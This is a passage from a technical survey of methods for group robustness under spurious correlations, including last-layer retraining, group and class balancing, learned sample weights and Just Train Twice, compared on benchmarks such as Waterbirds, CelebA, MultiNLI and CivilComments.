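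The results for group DRO support the same conclusion. Retraining the last layer did not improve group DRO's best runs, so that layer was already close to the best one for the features. Retraining did improve upsampling with early stopping, by 13 points on Waterbirds and six on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO, but not upsampling, for worst-group accuracy, which probably explains part of the difference.

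Early stopping and weight decay also act mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, full-length upsampling scored 35 points lower than early-stopped upsampling before retraining, but only four points lower afterwards. Most of the decline during long training is therefore reversible, because the network still has the core feature but gives it less weight. The remaining four-point gap is larger than the variation between runs, so long upsampling may have damaged the features slightly. Networks trained on CelebA without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

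The choice of pretrained network affects the features much more than the training method does. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 image networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that those with higher average accuracy after ordinary training also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. On MultiNLI, replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large, a larger and more advanced language model, raised worst-group accuracy after retraining from 73.8% to 84.8%. This fits the earlier finding that larger pretrained networks are often more robust.

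### When the core feature is missing

Retraining the last layer can only use information in the frozen features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit on artificial images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious attribute. The bottom half determined the label and showed a harder digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. They trained small networks from random weights, with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

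When the spurious correlation was 95% or 99%, a new last layer could classify the bottom half of the image almost as well as a network that had never seen the spurious digit. At 100%, the original networks relied on the top half alone and had zero worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer still worked for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network only on the handwritten digits from the top halves. Retraining its last layer gave 92.1% on clothing, about the same as for the network trained at 100% correlation, so the good result at 100% correlation does not show that the network had learned about clothing from the labels. General-purpose image features were enough for this easy task. For cars and trucks, the same procedure gave only 61.4%.

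A test with coloured digits shows a more gradual decline. The task had five classes, each with a usual colour, and a network trained without that correlation reached 94.5%.

| Share of training digits in the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

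A small dataset can also limit what retraining recovers. Waterbirds has too few pictures for a network to learn about birds from scratch, and without pretraining, the network's worst-group accuracy was 6.9% before retraining and 53.9% afterwards. Very strong weight decay can prevent useful features from forming too. With the strongest setting that Izmailov and colleagues tried on MultiNLI, retraining raised worst-group accuracy only from 1.7% to 3.2%.

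The early layers of a network sometimes contain the core feature, but later layers discard it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Training the whole network on changed data can also achieve more than retraining only the last layer when the desired behaviour is far from the original one. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people rely more on shape. Kirichenko and colleagues compared networks on images in which shape and texture indicated different classes. A standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the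 last layer is therefore enough on the usual benchmarks, but not for every kind of bias.

### Retraining works only with better-balanced data

Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on new data and balances that data. Hill and colleagues separated the effects of these two steps by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1.0 in both the training set and the held-out set. They discarded examples to reach each ratio, kept the total amount of data fixed, and made the classes equal in size. To make the comparison fair, they gave ordinary training all the data that the two-stage method used, including the held-out set.

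Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the held-out set was less balanced, retraining made the network less robust. When the two sets were equally balanced, both approaches gave very similar results, especially on CivilComments. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small Swin Transformer, a different type of image network from the ResNet-50 used in the main experiments.

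For each of the five held-out ratios, Hill and colleagues also calculated the correlation between worst-group accuracy after ordinary training and after retraining.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

They interpret the high correlations as further evidence that group balance determines the result. But each coefficient is for a single held-out ratio, so only the training set's ratio can vary within it. If only the held-out ratio mattered, accuracy after retraining would not follow the training ratio. The correlations therefore suggest that balance in the first stage still affects the features somewhat, although they don't show how much. The direct comparison of the two approaches is better evidence that held-out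 balance is important.

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1:1, so equal groups are not always the best target.

Hill and colleagues first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The majority group would dominate that point, while held-out examples would stay spread out and so allow a fairer boundary. But they found no clear collapse on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

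### Methods that balance the groups indirectly

The finding that retraining needs better-balanced data appears to conflict with two methods that fit the retrained last layer without group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) proposed one of them, class-balanced last-layer retraining, in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. It applies class upsampling to the held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy when they retrained on half of the validation set. The first column is for training the whole network with class upsampling on the training and held-out data together.

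| Dataset | Class upsampling, no retraining | Retrained, no balancing | Retrained, class-balanced | Retrained, group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

In a second experiment, LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data. They called it a "free lunch" because the method used no extra data or labels and the groups were equally unbalanced in both parts of the data.

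Hill and colleagues offer a less surprising explanation. The baseline on CelebA and CivilComments was class upsampling of the whole network. Worst-group accuracy collapses under that method, so much of the gain came from repairing a poor first stage. On Waterbirds, the validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so it is already better balanced than the training set. This also explains why retraining without balancing helped on Waterbirds but not on the other datasets.

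The point about Waterbirds applies only to retraining on the validation set. LaBonte and colleagues also ran the 95% split on the training set alone. But when Hill and colleagues held out part of the training set and balanced neither stage, retraining did not help on Waterbirds or the other three benchmarks.

Class balancing still has an effect on CelebA, where it raises the share of blond men, and even a few minority examples can help a lot. LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of worst-group examples in a class-balanced held-out set, up to full group balance. On average over the four datasets, the first quarter of these examples produced 67% of the total gain over ordinary training.

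The other method is *automatic feature reweighting*, from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. They train a network normally on 80% of the training data and use the remaining 20% to retrain the last layer. Each held-out example $i$ gets the weight

$$\mu_i\propto\frac{e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{n_{y_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on examples that the network got wrong. At $\gamma=4.4$, an example with a probability of 5% counts about 52 times as much as one from the same class with a probability of 95%. The examples must be new to the network, because it has usually fitted its training examples from every group and so its errors there no longer reveal the minority.

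On Waterbirds, this value of $\gamma$ produces fairly balanced groups without any group labels:

| Group | Share of training data | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 15% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 31% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 31% |

Automatic feature reweighting reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, although Qiu and colleagues used group labels to choose its settings. Hill and colleagues classify the method as implicit group balancing by loss weighting. With $\gamma=0$, it becomes class-balanced retraining.

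CelebA tests this account because weights based on the first network's predictions cannot balance the groups there. That network often misclassifies blond women as well as blond men, and the women are far more numerous, so they receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the best weights from the predictions and class labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. Weights based on the true groups raised worst-group accuracy to about 86% with the same features, so better balance improved the result without changing them.

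LaBonte and colleagues also adjusted the last layer on small, class-balanced random samples of held-out data. They obtained 80.2% on CelebA, compared with 73.7% from the whole held-out set, and take this as a reason to question how much group balance matters. But the standard deviation over the three runs was 6.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why retraining one layer is more stable

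Retraining the last layer can restore robustness that a network lost through upsampling. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues got very poor worst-group accuracy when they weighted the loss by class, but class-balanced retraining of the last layer brought the same network to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced result. They attribute the collapse to how the whole network changes during training, not to the class proportions. Retraining only the last layer avoids these changes because the features stay fixed.

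When upsampling repeats a portrait of a blond man hundreds of times, training the whole network can make it learn features that recognise that particular portrait. Training only a new last layer can only change the weights on existing features. The loss is also convex in this case, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Retraining the last layer on new examples matters as much as freezing the features. A network may have memorised its minority training examples, in which case their features differ from those of new minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features for Waterbirds and found this mismatch for training images but not for held-out ones. On CelebA, retraining the last layer on examples the network had already seen gave 80.7% worst-group accuracy, while retraining it on validation data gave 88.3%.

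Kirichenko and colleagues reset different numbers of layers to random weights and retrained them on the same small, balanced validation set. Retraining more layers was less effective.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The result in the last row is mainly due to a lack of data, since a few hundred images are too few to train a whole network from scratch. A fairer test started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned the whole network on the balanced validation set. This approach reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below deep feature reweighting on each dataset.

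The last layer can still overfit when it is trained alone. The balanced subsets contain only 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the layer has more weights than there are training examples. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

Retraining only the last layer on upsampled data also gives mixed results on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 67.7% with group-balanced sampling from the validation set, and Hill and colleagues also found subsetting better there. LaBonte and colleagues, however, reported 87.0% in 2023 for group-balanced retraining with upsampling. They used an L2 penalty on the weights, while Hill and colleagues used no explicit regularisation, which may account for part of the difference. Freezing the features prevents upsampling from damaging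 them, but the result can still depend on how strongly the penalty limits the weights.

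## Whether equal group sizes are the right target

Most of the methods described so far aim for groups of equal size, whether they train a whole network or only its last layer. Equal groups remove the correlation between label and attribute, but so do many unequal mixtures. On some datasets, an unequal mixture may work better. On others, the classifier still relies on the attribute after the groups are balanced.

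### Unequal mixtures that match balance

Pan and colleagues asked which training mixtures produce a good classifier for test data with equal groups. They model the bird and background cues with two bell curves each. A cue's *separability* $m$ is the square of the distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of either curve to the midpoint between them. A classifier that uses only a cue with $m=2$ is right 92.1% of the time.

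Three numbers describe a training mixture: the share $\beta$ of examples in the first class, and the shares $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ of the first and second class in which the background matches the label. For each mixture, Pan and colleagues find the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on the training data. Its accuracy on a group is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+s\,\tau\,m_2+y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right).$$

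The symbols mean the following:

- $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.
- $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the separabilities of the bird and the background.
- $y$ is $+1$ for the first class and $-1$ for the second.
- $s$ is $+1$ if the background matches the label and $-1$ if it doesn't.
- $\tau$ is the weight that the classifier puts on the background, relative to the bird.
- $b$ is a constant that favours the first class when it is positive.

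The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign on $m_1$ for the second class. The version here matches the equations Pan and colleagues use to solve for $\tau$ and $b$.

The training mixture affects accuracy only through $\tau$ and $b$. With equal groups, both are zero, and every group's accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{m_1})$. The table gives the results of solving the equations for five mixtures with $m_1=m_2=2$, values that Pan and colleagues regard as moderate separability.

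| Training mixture | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Equal classes, 90% of both on water | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Classes 60:40, backgrounds equally common in each | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| Equal classes, 65% of each on the matching background | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Equal classes, 95% of each on the matching background | 84.1% | 70.9% |

The second mixture does exactly as well as equal groups, although two of its groups are nine times as large as the other two. Water is equally common behind both kinds of bird, so the background's term in the log-odds is zero. With unlimited data, the backgrounds therefore don't have to be equally common overall.

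Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy over groups for a grid of 117,649 mixtures. Equal groups scored 0.921 and the 90th percentile was 0.918, so a tenth of the mixtures were at most 0.003 below equal groups. The gap can be larger for the worst group. The mixture with 65% matching backgrounds has an average accuracy right at the 90th percentile, but its worst-group accuracy is 2.5 points lower than with equal groups.

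They then trained real networks on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets, including a version of Waterbirds with adjustable group sizes. On that dataset, the best tenth of the mixtures scored 95.9% to 96.6% on average over groups, compared with 95.3% for equal groups. Each mixture had only one training run, so picking the best of 343 favours lucky runs. A fairer test used a second type of network, a Vision Transformer, on the mixtures that had done best with the first. It scored 95.8% to 97.3%, compared with 96.1% for equal groups. The results are stronger evidence that many mixtures match equal groups than that some beat them.

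### Choosing which examples to add

If many mixtures are good enough, the quickest way to improve a dataset may not be to move straight towards equal groups. Pan and colleagues calculate a direction from their formula:

1. Train a network on the existing data and measure its accuracy on each of the four groups.
2. Solve the four accuracy equations for the four unknowns $m_1$, $m_2$, $\tau$ and $b$.
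3. Calculate how the average accuracy over groups, $A$, would change with $\alpha_+$, $\alpha_-$ and $\beta$.
4. Move the mixture a small step in the direction in which $A$ rises fastest, and repeat the calculation from there.
5. Add or remove examples until the data have the resulting mixture.

With $p=(\alpha_+,\alpha_-,\beta)$ and step size $\delta$, the fourth step is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p+\delta\,\frac{\nabla_pA}{\|\nabla_pA\|}.$$

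The network needs to be trained only once, because the later steps use the estimated separabilities. This direction differs most from the direction towards equal groups when one class is very rare. In that case, correcting the class proportions is more urgent than making the backgrounds equally common.

Pan and colleagues compared the two directions from three starting mixtures on each of four datasets, adding the same number of examples either way. After 15 steps, the calculated direction gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. They chose starting mixtures where the theory predicted a clear difference, so these gains are not typical. With three runs per comparison, seven of the 12 differences in average accuracy over groups were significant at the 5% level.

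The same calculation can provide a target for upsampling. Pan and colleagues tested this on 9,000 Waterbirds-style pictures in which one class was much smaller than the other and the same background was more common in both classes.

| Group | Original pictures | Equal groups | Calculated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small class, common background | 1,124 | 6,404 | 5,799 |
| Small class, rare background | 28 | 6,404 | 857 |
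| Large class, common background | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 |
| Large class, rare background | 1,444 | 6,404 | 811 |

The calculated target makes the classes nearly equal, at 48% and 52%. The common background appears in 87% of one class and 89% of the other, so the background is almost useless for predicting the label. This target resembles the mixture with 90% water backgrounds, which in theory did as well as equal groups.

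In practice, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% on the original data, 36.6% with equal groups and 54.1% with the calculated target. Repetition is a likely reason for the difference between the two targets, because making the groups equal requires repeating each of the 28 rarest pictures about 229 times, compared with 31 times for the calculated target. When two mixtures are equally good in theory, the one that needs less repetition may be the better choice for upsampling.

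Pan and colleagues ran the same test with subsetting, and the calculated target reached 84.8%. This can't be compared with their result for equal groups, because the worst-group accuracy printed for equal groups (83.7%) is higher than the average over groups (77.7%), which is impossible. The calculated subset also had 454 pictures, while the equal one had 112, so even a valid comparison couldn't have separated the effect of proportions from the effect of more data.

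### Learning the weights from data

Another approach is to learn how much weight each example should have, without fixing the group proportions in advance. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, combined this with last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on 90% of the training data, then freeze all layers except the last.
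2. Give the remaining 10% equal weights and fit a new last layer to them.
3. Measure the loss of each group on a separate target set with group labels.
4. Estimate how changing the weight of each held-out example would change these losses.
5. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce the losses, with more emphasis on groups with high losses, and lower the others.
6. Refit the last layer and repeat steps 3 to 5, 50 or 100 times in all.

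The fourth step uses an *influence function*, which estimates the effect of a small change in one example's weight without retraining. For example $i$ with weight $w_i$, and a group $g$ with target loss $L_g$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_g}{\partial w_i}=-\,\nabla L_g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the example, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of the last layer, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If the result is negative, more weight on the example lowers the group's loss. The formula is exact for sufficiently small changes, because the last layer has a single best solution when the loss includes an L2 penalty.

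The weights that produced the best models gave minority groups more total weight and most majority groups less, but the group totals were not equal on any of the four standard benchmarks. The table compares the new method's worst-group accuracy with that of deep feature reweighting, which uses equal groups, and that of a version of the new method that leaves out the curvature.

| Dataset | Equal groups | Learned weights | Learned weights, no curvature |
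|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 92.9% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 71.7% | 68.9% |

Learned weights helped most on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy rose by 3.8 points but average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.8%. They made no difference on Waterbirds and were slightly worse than equal groups on CelebA. Abandoning equal groups isn't enough by itself, since poorly estimated weights were no better than equal groups on any dataset (last column).

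The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group proportions. The learned weights vary within groups as well as between them, so the method can give more weight to particularly useful examples. The methods also fit the last layer to different data. Deep feature reweighting uses the validation set, while Qiao and colleagues use held-out training data and reserve the validation set for choosing the weights and the final model.

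Hill and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying only the minority-to-majority ratio. On MultiNLI, performance declined as the groups approached equal size. They attribute this to the best mixture for that dataset giving more weight to the majority groups, which would also fit group DRO's lead there. On the other datasets, more balance generally helped, and they consider equal groups often close to the best choice.

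### When the proportions hardly matter

A group's share of the training data sometimes has almost no effect on accuracy for that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the size of the effect depends on how far a network separates the groups in its internal representation. If the network represents X-rays of women and men with the same diagnosis similarly, what it learns from one sex also applies to the other.

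Their experiments group the data by an attribute alone, such as sex, age or scanner type, whereas the spurious-correlation benchmarks group it by label and attribute together. The experiments therefore test whether both values of an attribute need to be common in the training data, but not whether the attribute has to be independent of the label.

Alloula and colleagues first trained a network on a random part of a dataset. They then fine-tuned it on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tasks were to recognise odd and even digits, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, skin lesions, and toxic comments. For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the group's share.

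On the medical and text datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 14 points as its share of the data goes from 0 to 100%. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. For skin images, leaving out one source lowered accuracy on that source by almost ten points.

To measure separation, Alloula and colleagues used the *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They calculated it for each class separately. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in both classes, then two classifiers fitted to the same frozen features satisfy

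$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a-\mathrm{Acc}''_a|\ \le\ 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_a$ is accuracy on group $a$ and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is overall accuracy. If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy doesn't change, a different training mixture can change a group's accuracy by at most four points. The bound requires both groups to have the same class proportions in the test set. Otherwise, two classifiers with equal overall accuracy could favour different classes and differ greatly on one of the groups.

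In the digit task, red and green digits had similar representations, and accuracy on either colour hardly depended on its share. The representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart, at a distance of 0.17, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply as its share fell. At that distance the bound allows a change of 34 points, so it is too loose to predict the size of the drop.

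Separation also predicted sensitivity on the other datasets. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Three common explanations did not predict sensitivity consistently: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the first network did on it, and how unequal its classes were.

They also tested whether separation is a cause. A penalty during the first stage of training reduced the distance by about 13%, and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This is weak evidence because the slope was already so small.

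In two large networks pretrained on more than a million medical images, imaging attributes such as the view of the X-ray were the most separated. Balancing these attributes raised average accuracy across the groups by two to three points, while balancing sex or ethnicity had little effect. Someone with a limited budget could therefore measure separation first and collect balanced data only for well-separated attributes. The experiments did not test a strong correlation between sex and diagnosis, so they do not show that it is safe to leave one in the data.

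### When independence in the data is not enough

A more basic objection is that equal group sizes may not restore robustness. Schrouff and colleagues analyse this with *causal graphs*, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. Balancing works in cases like Waterbirds, where the kind of bird and the background both influence the picture but each affects a different part of it.

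They prove that two conditions are sufficient. First, within each class, the core feature is unrelated to the attribute. Second, once the attribute is known, the rest of the input contains no further information about the label or the core feature. The first condition usually fails when the input influences the label rather than the reverse.

An online shop that predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful provides an example. Good reviews get more helpful votes, and readers in one section of the shop are also more generous than those in the other. The text reveals both the quality of the review and the section. The causal graph is

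$$\text{quality}\ \rightarrow\ \text{vote}\ \leftarrow\ \text{section}.$$

Suppose there are 100 reviews for each combination of quality and section. In the generous section, readers vote 90% of the good reviews helpful and 50% of the poor ones. In the strict section, the figures are 50% and 10%. The table shows the counts before and after weighting each group, defined by vote and section, to a total of 100.

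| Group | Good, before | Poor, before | Good, after | Poor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, strict section | 50 | 10 | 83 | 17 |
| Helpful, generous section | 90 | 50 | 64 | 36 |
| Not helpful, strict section | 50 | 90 | 36 | 64 |
| Not helpful, generous section | 10 | 50 | 17 | 83 |

After balancing, half of the reviews in each section are voted helpful, so the section alone no longer predicts the vote. But quality and section, which were unrelated, are now correlated. Good reviews make up 60% of the strict section and 40% of the generous one, because a helpful vote is stronger evidence of quality when it comes from strict readers, and balancing gives more weight to the reviews that strict readers voted helpful.

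The section also remains useful to a classifier that has access to the review's quality. Before balancing, a good review had a 50% chance of being helpful in the strict section and a 90% chance in the generous one. After balancing, the chances are 70% and 79%. Balancing therefore greatly reduces the section's value to the classifier without removing it. The log-odds derivation doesn't apply here because it assumes that the two cues are independent within each class.

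Schrouff and colleagues ran a similar test on real Amazon reviews, using an artificial change to common words as the attribute. On test reviews without the correlation, worst-group accuracy was 9.2% after class balancing and 39.9% after balancing label and attribute together. Balancing both was much better than balancing only the classes, but accuracy was still poor.

For this kind of task, they recommend training on the original data with a penalty that makes predictions unrelated to the attribute. Adding the penalty after balancing can be harmful. In the balanced shop data, good reviews are more common in the strict section, so a classifier could satisfy the penalty only by discarding some of its information about quality.

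Balancing groups can also fail when a single feature depends on both label and attribute. Suppose that a mark appears in a picture if the label is 1, the attribute is 1, or both are. With 100 examples in each of the four groups, 300 pictures have the mark, and 200 of those have label 1. A classifier that uses only the mark should predict label 1 whenever it appears, which is wrong for every example with label 0 and attribute 1. Schrouff and colleagues' digit experiment with such a feature likewise had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Penalizing dependence between prediction and attribute within each class markedly improved the result there.

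### Correlations worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue more broadly that balancing away every correlation in a dataset would also remove useful knowledge. In language, almost every word is correlated with some label, and many of these correlations reflect what the words mean.

Group balancing is narrower because it targets a single attribute that someone has labelled spurious. On Waterbirds, it stops the background from predicting the label but keeps the correlation between webbed feet and waterbirds. It also removes only the correlation between the attribute alone and the label. After balancing MultiNLI, a negation word by itself no longer predicts "contradiction", but a network can still learn that "he slept" and "he never slept" contradict each other.

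The objection is stronger when the named attribute is partly relevant, as answer length is for reward models, and when there are more attributes to balance.

### Several spurious attributes at once

Each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds, of which 5% are on land. If a second, unrelated attribute also matched the label in 95% of cases, only about three waterbirds would have the less common value of both attributes. Equalizing the groups would raise their share of the class from 0.25% to 25%, so training would draw each of them 100 times as often, compared with ten times for one attribute.

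Balancing only one attribute can leave others correlated with the label. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to their digit images, with its position correlated with the label, and balanced only the colour of the noise. On test images with neither correlation, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 83.6% in the version without the cross. Adding a penalty on the use of colour reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network then relied on the cross.

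Balancing one attribute can also strengthen the label's correlation with another. Suppose 90 of 100 waterbirds are on water and half of those pictures have a photographer's watermark, while all ten pictures on land have one. The watermark appears on 55% of the waterbirds. Once training draws the land and water pictures equally often, it appears on 75% of the waterbirds drawn. If half of the landbird pictures have a watermark both before and after balancing, the gap between the classes grows from 5 to 25 percentage points, which makes the watermark more useful for telling them apart.

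Class balancing can have a similar side effect. In an example from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of the data belongs to the positive class. All of the positive examples and a third of the negative ones have an attribute, so half of the data has it. Class balancing raises that share to two thirds.

Other attributes may also explain why balancing is not always enough on CelebA. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on 4,096 portraits balanced by hair colour and gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, still below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Pretraining narrowed this gap but did not close it. They suspect that another attribute was involved but did not identify one. With only 400 test portraits, the accuracy on each group is uncertain by several points.

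Equal group sizes are not clearly defined when groups overlap. The version of CivilComments that Qiao and colleagues use has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two classes, and a comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups. A sampler that picks all 16 groups equally often therefore draws such comments more often than comments that mention only one identity.

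Pan and colleagues extended their method to car pictures with two spurious attributes, the background and a nearby object. Adding data in the calculated direction again worked better than moving towards equal groups. They describe the eight group shares with five numbers, one for the class proportions and four for how often each attribute matches each class. Five numbers are enough only if the two attributes are unrelated within each class, so the method would miss a problem like the watermark.

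## When group labels are missing or wrong

Group balancing needs a group label for every training example, and most datasets don't have these labels. Practitioners can instead balance something already known, such as the classes, or estimate the groups. Even when group labels exist, some may be wrong, and a small error rate can undo much of the balancing.

### Class balancing as a stand-in

Class balancing doesn't change the mix of groups within each class, so it can even out the groups only when most of the imbalance is between classes. The table shows the ratio of the largest group's size to the smallest's. The last column repeats the gains in worst-group accuracy that Idrissi and colleagues obtained from class upsampling.

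| Dataset | Largest group ÷ smallest, original data | After class balancing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 11.6 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| CelebA | 51.6 | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 62.5 | 19.0 | 0.6 |
| MultiNLI | 44.3 | 44.3 | 0.4 |

On CivilComments, class balancing almost balances the groups too, with each making up 19% to 31% of the draws. On CelebA, it makes blond men more common, but blond women still outnumber them by more than 16 to 1. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal, so nothing changes.

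On average, ordinary training scored 73.5%, class upsampling 76.2% and group upsampling 78.4%, so class upsampling achieved just over half of group upsampling's gain over ordinary training. However, all three figures depend on group labels for validation.

Class balancing fails completely when the classes are already similar in size and the spurious correlation is very strong. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) includes a task with coloured digits in five classes of similar size, where 99.5% of the training digits in each class have the same colour. Worst-group accuracy was zero with both ordinary training and class balancing.

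### Upsampling a first network's errors

An ordinarily trained network gets many minority examples wrong, so its errors give a rough indication of the groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a simple method:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it fits the whole training set. The best stopping point was 60 epochs on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on the text datasets.
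2. Collect all the training examples that this network gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set with many copies of each error and one copy of everything else. The best number of copies was 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and six on the text datasets.
4. Train a second network on the new set.
5. Choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

The table compares the original results with those of Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned ordinary training more thoroughly.

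| Dataset | Ordinary, Liu and colleagues | Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues | Ordinary, Idrissi and colleagues | Just Train Twice, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 61.3% | 67.8% |

In the original experiments, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Against the stronger baseline, it helped only on CivilComments. Its average of 74.1% was below class upsampling's 76.2%, and each epoch took almost twice as long. The method has two extra settings to tune, so a fixed limit of 50 random trials may have put it at a disadvantage.

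On CivilComments, Just Train Twice was close to class upsampling. Liu and colleagues' error rates for each identity imply that the first network labelled almost every comment non-toxic. About 96% of its errors were toxic comments, and they included nearly all the toxic comments in the training set. Copying these errors six times therefore mostly balanced the classes. Consistent with this, Idrissi and colleagues obtained 67.8% with Just Train Twice and 67.5% with class upsampling.

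On Waterbirds, the errors are more informative about the groups. The table shows the estimated breakdown of the errors by group, based on the published rates, and each group's share of the new training set.

| Group | Training pictures | Errors | Share after copying errors 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 16% |
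| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 48% |

More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, whose background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network got them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. The new groups are far from equal in size, but this mixture also removes most of the correlation between background and label, since water now appears behind 75% of the waterbirds and 64% of the landbirds.

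When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the errors, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. With 100 copies of each remaining error, water would appear behind 18% of the waterbirds and 64% of the landbirds, which reverses the correlation.

The choice of pictures within each group seems to matter little. Replacing each error with a random picture from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points, to 86%. This drop is well within the variation between runs, since Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.5 points for this method on Waterbirds.

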